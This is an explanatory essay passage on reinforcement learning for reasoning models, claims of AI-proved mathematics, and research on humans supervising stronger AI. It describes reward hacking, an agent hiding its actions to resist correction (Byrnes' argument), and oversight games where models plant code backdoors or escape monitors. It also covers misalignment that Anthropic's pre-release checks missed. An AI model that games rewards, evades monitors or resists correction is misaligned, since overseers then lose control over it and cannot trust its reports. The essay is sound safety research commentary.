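| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

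The examples made the model far better at following instructions, but the final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. DeepSeek blamed the initial fall on the small number of examples. A human style of reasoning may also suit the model less well, and the scores are consistent with both explanations. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, accepting slightly lower performance to make its output more readable.

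Imitation still did a lot of the work. The first few thousand examples alone took the base model from 15.6% to 59.0% on AIME.

For requests whose answers no program can check, DeepSeek used a neural network trained to predict which answer is more helpful. It used the network's scores as a reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because training on them for longer led to reward hacking. It had kept such networks out of the reasoning stages for the same reason.

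### Formal proofs and self-made tasks

Comparing final results works for AIME, where every answer is a whole number, but a proof has no single result to compare. DeepMind's AlphaProof therefore writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. Silver and Sutton report in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the proof checker. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

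A year later OpenAI reported a gold-medal score, 35 points out of 42, for an experimental language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that three former olympiad winners graded the proofs and that the model had no proof checker or other tools. OpenAI used reinforcement learning in training the model but did not disclose how. The result suggests that skill learned from checkable answers can carry over to work that people have to judge.

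AlphaProof and R1-Zero both need a supply of problems. Absolute Zero, a system that Andrew Zhao and colleagues described in 2025, has a pretrained model write its own. The model proposes small programming puzzles, such as working out a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output, and then tries to solve them. The system runs code to check that the puzzles are valid and the solutions correct. The model gets no reward for proposing a puzzle that it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so a puzzle it solves a quarter of the time gets 0.75. This encourages the model to propose hard puzzles that it can sometimes solve, although a hard puzzle isn't necessarily useful.

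### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

If reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces now and then, it may add nothing new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, the expected value is

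$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For example, a base model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second. The average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

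Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, accuracy on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

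Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers lie between 0 and 999, so a program guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These numbers are small, but the programming results support them, since code that passes a full set of tests is rarely a guess.

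They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every $k$, so imitating a stronger model had added reasoning ability that training on the reward had not.

However, pass@k is a generous measure of ability, because a model that finds a proof once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves gave Move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so by a similar standard the network could already produce the move, but AlphaGo needed search and a value network to select it.

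DeepSeek's explanation is similar to that of Yue and colleagues, that pretraining supplies plausible candidates and reinforcement learning selects the good ones. Researchers disagree about whether this limit is permanent. Yue and colleagues attributed it to current methods and left open whether much longer training would overcome it. Increasing the attempts per question from 8 to 32 had helped slightly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the limit can be overcome with *curriculum* training, which presents tasks in a chosen order, usually from easier to harder. A plausible mechanism is that training on easy problems raises the success rate on harder ones, for example from practically zero to 1 in 16, so the harder ones begin to produce a reward too.

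### "The Era of Experience" and its critics

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think this kind of training should go much further. They argue that imitation can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman in most important fields, because new theorems and technologies are not in human data. An agent trained 300 years ago on experts' answers would have reasoned in Newton's terms, and it would have needed experiments to move beyond them.

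Their objection extends to human ratings. An expert who scores a proposed cake recipe by reading it will mark down a good idea that looks strange, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call a signal based on real consequences a *grounded reward*, and suggest others such as exam results, heart rate or the measured strength of a material. They propose that agents learn from long streams of such experience instead of short conversations. Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

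The essay gives no measurements for its claim that progress from human data is slowing. Its claim that agents trained on human judgement can't go beyond existing human knowledge is also too strong, since a model can combine facts that no single teacher knew. But the argument fits the record in games, where results mattered more than playing like experts.

A grounded reward can still be the wrong one, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that turns a user's goal into a reward. To improve someone's fitness, for example, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would be corrected over time based on the user's satisfaction, so that people could change a reward for making paperclips before production used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment and that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene.

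Byrnes agrees that such agents could become very powerful but expects the plan to fail. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Developers would ordinarily notice this, switch the agent off and fix the reward, as they could with the boat in CoastRunners. Byrnes accepts that this approach works today and will for some time, but he argues that it will stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle and hide what it is doing.

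He adds that language models mostly get their good behavior from the people they imitate. An agent that learned almost entirely from heart rates and exam results would lack that source, and he thinks it would almost certainly be faking any kindness it showed. This is a prediction about systems nobody has built, and it is much stronger than his examples of reward hacking can support. Silver and Sutton give no argument that people will always see a problem and correct it before the agent can stop them, which their remedy requires.

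### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest test of how far checkable rewards can take a model. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated. Experts wrote those problems and knew the answers, so a model has to solve open problems to show that it can go beyond all of them.

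On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten have complete proofs in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that company staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, while the model produced the mathematical arguments. The company claimed that each result cost less than $2,000, but Willison noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If it had tried 100 problems to solve ten, the total cost per solution would be ten times as high.

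In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said it took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, or about 11 for every family. This ratio isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and of a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis.

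Far fewer of these have machine-checked proofs than in August. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results. Readers have to rely on the written argument for the rest, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some may contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication, leaving 719, because a sign error in one affected the other two. It also revised 14 others.

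Even a Lean proof needs some human checking. The computer confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement matches the open problem and that nobody had already solved the problem.

There was little independent confirmation in the days after the release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, but International Business Times Australia reports that the group has not endorsed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions include the Riemann work, whose text people had edited. OpenAI did not publish its prompts. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland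 told Scientific American that claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt should count as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

His doubt is about how the model found the proofs, which has less bearing on whether they are correct. The ten August results are the best evidence that a system has gone beyond expert work, because anyone can run the proof checker on them. A problem's age is only a rough human baseline, though, because it shows that nobody had published a solution but not how many experts had seriously tried. The October manuscripts are unformalised, so they need human readers, and few people have the knowledge and time to read them.

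## 2017 to 2026: tests of how people can supervise stronger systems

A program can check a formal proof but not whether a robot's backflip looks right or whether a city has chosen the better tram plan, so people have to provide the training signal for such work. By 2016, researchers had described how human feedback fails when the judge knows less than the system, but they had run few experiments. They have since tested several remedies.

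### Learning a reward from comparisons

It is hard to steer every joint of a one-legged simulated robot through a backflip, or to write a reward that produces one. It is easy to say which of two short clips looks more like a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on such comparisons. Three processes run at the same time:

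1. The robot's policy acts in the simulation, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the reward predicted by a second network, the *reward model*.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. A person marks which is better, or that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

The reward model gives a reward $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ to each observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. Its prediction that a person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 is

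$$\hat P[1 \succ 2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}.$$

If the rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the predicted chance that the person picks the first is 73%. The training loss, which is the same kind AlexNet used, is 0.31 if they pick the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. People sometimes click on the wrong clip however clear the difference is, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the predicted chance from 73% to 71%.

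The robot learned to do one backflip after another and land upright each time. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching it, so there is no score.

They also tested the agent on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real reward from it. On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for it to do almost as well as an agent trained on the real reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

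People also had to keep making comparisons during training. When the agent learned Pong from comparisons collected only at the start, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the game, and the agent learned to maximize that incomplete reward.

The method doesn't require people who can do the task, but it does require people who can recognise when it is done well. It became known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* and a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT, where people judge written answers instead of clips. If people prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one, the reward model learns that preference too.

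### AlphaGo Zero as a model for supervision

In October 2017, just after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Christiano suggested in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that the program's training loop, in which the network learns from its own search, could help with work that nobody can judge. He proposed replacing the search with thinking longer about a question, such as by splitting it into parts and calling the same model on each. If this longer process kept the model's good intentions, repeating the loop might produce a very capable system that is still well-intentioned.

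He described AlphaGo Zero's search as using "a rollout to see who wins", but it didn't use rollouts, unlike the original AlphaGo's search. The mistake doesn't affect the analogy, which depends only on the search playing better than the network alone.

A more important difference is that in Go one side eventually wins, even if both play badly, so the loop always gets some information from outside itself. A model that answers questions by consulting copies of itself has no such result to correct it. A reply below the essay conceded that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable, and gave this as one reason for running experiments.

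### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method. A human expert $H$ can put questions to several copies of the current model $X$, and the combination is called $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. These steps run in parallel:

1. The expert receives a question, asks $X$ a subquestion, reads the answer and asks the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions, the expert answers the original question. The program records every decision.
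2. A second model, $H'$, learns from these records to imitate the expert, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
3. $H'$ and copies of $X$ together answer many more questions.
4. $X$ learns by supervised learning to give the same answers directly.

One of their five tasks is like following a card through repeated identical shuffles of a pack of 64. The expert can look up where a single shuffle sends each card, so it can work out two or three shuffles unaided. Once $X$ has learned those answers, the expert can use them to work out four to seven. For 20 shuffles, the expert asks $X$ where the card is after ten, then where a card in that place will be after another ten. Each round doubles the range, so five rounds reach 63 shuffles.

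$X$ learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Amplification mainly saved expert time. The expert had to split up 6,000 to 24,000 questions, depending on the task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

However, the "human" in these experiments was a short program, and the questions all had exact answers and a known way to split them up. The experiments show that the loop can work without outside correction, but as Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge, they did not test whether people can split up real problems. Their example of a real problem is choosing between two designs for a transit system. A person could ask about the cost, usefulness and risks of each, and then split the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. But some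 subquestions, such as how much weight to give future costs, require judgement and can't be answered by looking something up.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In a critique that MIRI published with Christiano's replies, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy system. Christiano had described a large organisation of people who each work for one day and pass on their results, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky compared them to good people who each carry out a few steps of a computer program by hand. If none of them understands what the program does, their goodness can't affect what it is used for. The same would apply to an organisation whose members know only arithmetic and algebra but collectively design something that requires advanced calculus.

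Christiano answered that systems go wrong because something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, and to combine them in ways that add ability without introducing the problem. He wasn't relying on good parts adding up to a good whole. He agreed that well-meaning agents could together optimise for something harmful, and that the method would fail if they did. He thought the real disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be split up, and hoped to settle it with experiments.

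Yudkowsky also doubted that a model could imitate people well enough. He argued that beating the Go master Shusaku is easier than imitating him so closely that a scholar can't tell the difference. A system capable of such an imitation would already be dangerous, and a less exact imitation might have hidden behavior that nobody checks for. For example, a program that solves Rubik's cubes might also use the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals, which wouldn't be revealed by testing whether it solves the cube.

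Christiano accepted most of this. He didn't expect perfect imitation either, and relied instead on an overseer who is smarter than the model and can see into its workings, and on methods for finding the rare situations in which a model behaves badly. He called both hard problems and wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed." The card-shuffling experiment can't settle the disagreement, because its expert always splits the question correctly and no part of the system has an incentive to deceive.

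### Debate and recursive reward modelling

Researchers proposed two related methods in 2018. In *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which was more convincing. The hope is that a false argument has a weak point, which the opponent will find even if the judge wouldn't. In *recursive reward modelling*, people first train an assistant by judging its work, then use it to help them judge a stronger system. The assistant might point out errors in a long report.

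Amplification and debate both break a hard judgement into smaller ones. According to Christiano and colleagues, the difference is that an independent copy of the model answers the subquestions in amplification, whereas a debater with a position to defend answers them in debate. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) compared all three with other proposals by asking whether each had the right training goal, whether the trained model would actually pursue it, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones in training cost and performance. At the time, little experimental evidence supported any of them.

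### People helped by an unreliable model

Supervision of systems that know more than anyone is hard to test because nobody can tell whether it worked. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested an approach she called *sandwiching*, in which researchers choose tasks that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts check the results only at the end.

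Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers used an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes, and another 100 without it. One group answered specialised questions from a test called MMLU. The other group had only five minutes for each question from QuALITY, a test about short stories of about 5,000 words.

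| Accuracy, in percent | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. They learned to trust it on facts but not on long chains of reasoning, and to ask about each possible answer separately to see whether its responses contradicted each other.

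The researchers left out one of the five participants in each group because that person did far better without help than the others, and better than the model. Including these two would raise the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%, still well below the assisted scores of the other eight. A bigger problem is that participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which of their methods worked. People who supervise a system that knows more than they do won't have that feedback.

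The participants were also often certain of wrong answers. Their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the exam questions, but was correct on only 81% of those. The group had no apparent reason to doubt the other answers, about 16 in all. The model had been trained to be helpful, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model tries to mislead people.

### A weak model teaches a strong one

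Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. At OpenAI, they first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which shows roughly what it can do. The *performance gap recovered* is

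$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels would get 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copies all of its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, recovers none of the gap.

Random mistakes in the labels would cancel out, but a small model makes systematic ones. Researchers hope that a large model has already learned how to do the task from training on human text, and needs the labels only to identify which task people want.

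| Task | Share of gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest teachers, over 40% for small gaps | going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | further training on the text without labels |

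The confidence method adds a term to the loss that favours confident predictions by the student, even when they contradict the teacher. On the language questions, with the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It worked less well when the teacher and student were close in strength, and no method worked on all three tasks.

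The third task had the poorest results, and it matters most for supervision because developers use it to train reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that learning from human feedback will probably work badly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

Students also picked up more of their teacher's mistakes as training went on. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the examples once. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding it requires the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the teacher has to be fairly good and the student must not train on its labels for too long.

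It is unclear whether supervision works less well when the gap between teacher and student is wider. On the language questions, larger students recovered more of the gap with the same teacher, but on chess puzzles they recovered less. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on an image recognition test, the share recovered fell steadily as the gap widened.

Burns and colleagues also point out two ways their test may be too easy. The large model was trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, but nobody has written text that displays superhuman skill. A future model will also probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than a large model copies a small model's mistakes.

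### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the overseer's chances depend on the difference in ability. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini":

- In Debate, the Guard judges between two debaters.
- In Mafia, five villagers try to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
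- In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a hidden flaw that the Houdini has put into a program.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

Each model received one rating as Guard and one as Houdini in every game. With ratings $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

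The researchers then fitted lines showing how these ratings rise with a model's general ability. They measured general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

They used the lines to study *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a Guard is rated 800 points above a Houdini of equal general ability, and both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. A Houdini with 1,000 points more general ability than the Guard is then rated 200 points higher, and the Guard wins 24% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, the Guard at each of the two steps is rated 300 points higher than the Houdini and wins 85% of the time, so both steps succeed 72% of the time. If Houdinis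 have the advantage at equal ability, extra steps don't help.

For the real games, these are the estimated chances of success when the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and the number of steps is the best possible:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin, though it looks much better than the others. The more encouraging result is that better judges did better, while more able debaters were no better at misleading them.

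All four percentages come from the fitted lines. Engels and colleagues played only single steps, never a chain of overseers. No people acted as overseers, and the Houdinis were deceptive only because they were instructed to be. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, so real attacks could be harder to catch. The percentages are useful for comparing kinds of oversight, but they are a poor basis for estimating the chance of controlling a real system.

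### AI systems that work on supervision

By 2026 AI systems were doing some of this research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examines whether language models could help align models like themselves. Agents proposed ideas and ran experiments on how to train a strong model with only a weak model's supervision. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days for $18,000. Human researchers had recovered 23% in seven days.

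Anthropic took this as a sign that automating such research is already practical. But the agents were working to improve a score that a program could compute only because the correct labels were available, and reinforcement learning had already greatly improved models on tasks with computable scores. When nobody has the correct labels, people would have to judge the agents' research on its merits, which again raises the problem of how to supervise stronger systems.

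In a second, more practical study in August, Claude had to find training methods that correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to get round safeguards. Anthropic reports that Claude found methods for all ten without making the models less capable. The methods also worked on tests Claude had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had worked with.

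Anthropic's paper compared Claude with human researchers on deception. Claude's method closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the researchers. For example, a model that started out honest in 60% of cases would reach 94% with Claude's method and 68% with theirs. The paper describes the human methods as ideas from experienced researchers, while Claude improved its methods through repeated testing, so the difference may partly reflect how many attempts each side made.

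Anthropic also checked the results with Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. This is a stronger test than a fixed list of questions, but it can only find behaviour that its scenarios provoke. People may still be able to judge a model 4.7 times larger, so the study is better evidence that AI can speed up safety training than that people can supervise systems that surpass them.

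After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It has since added tests for the behaviour it found, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. But it wrote that the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.
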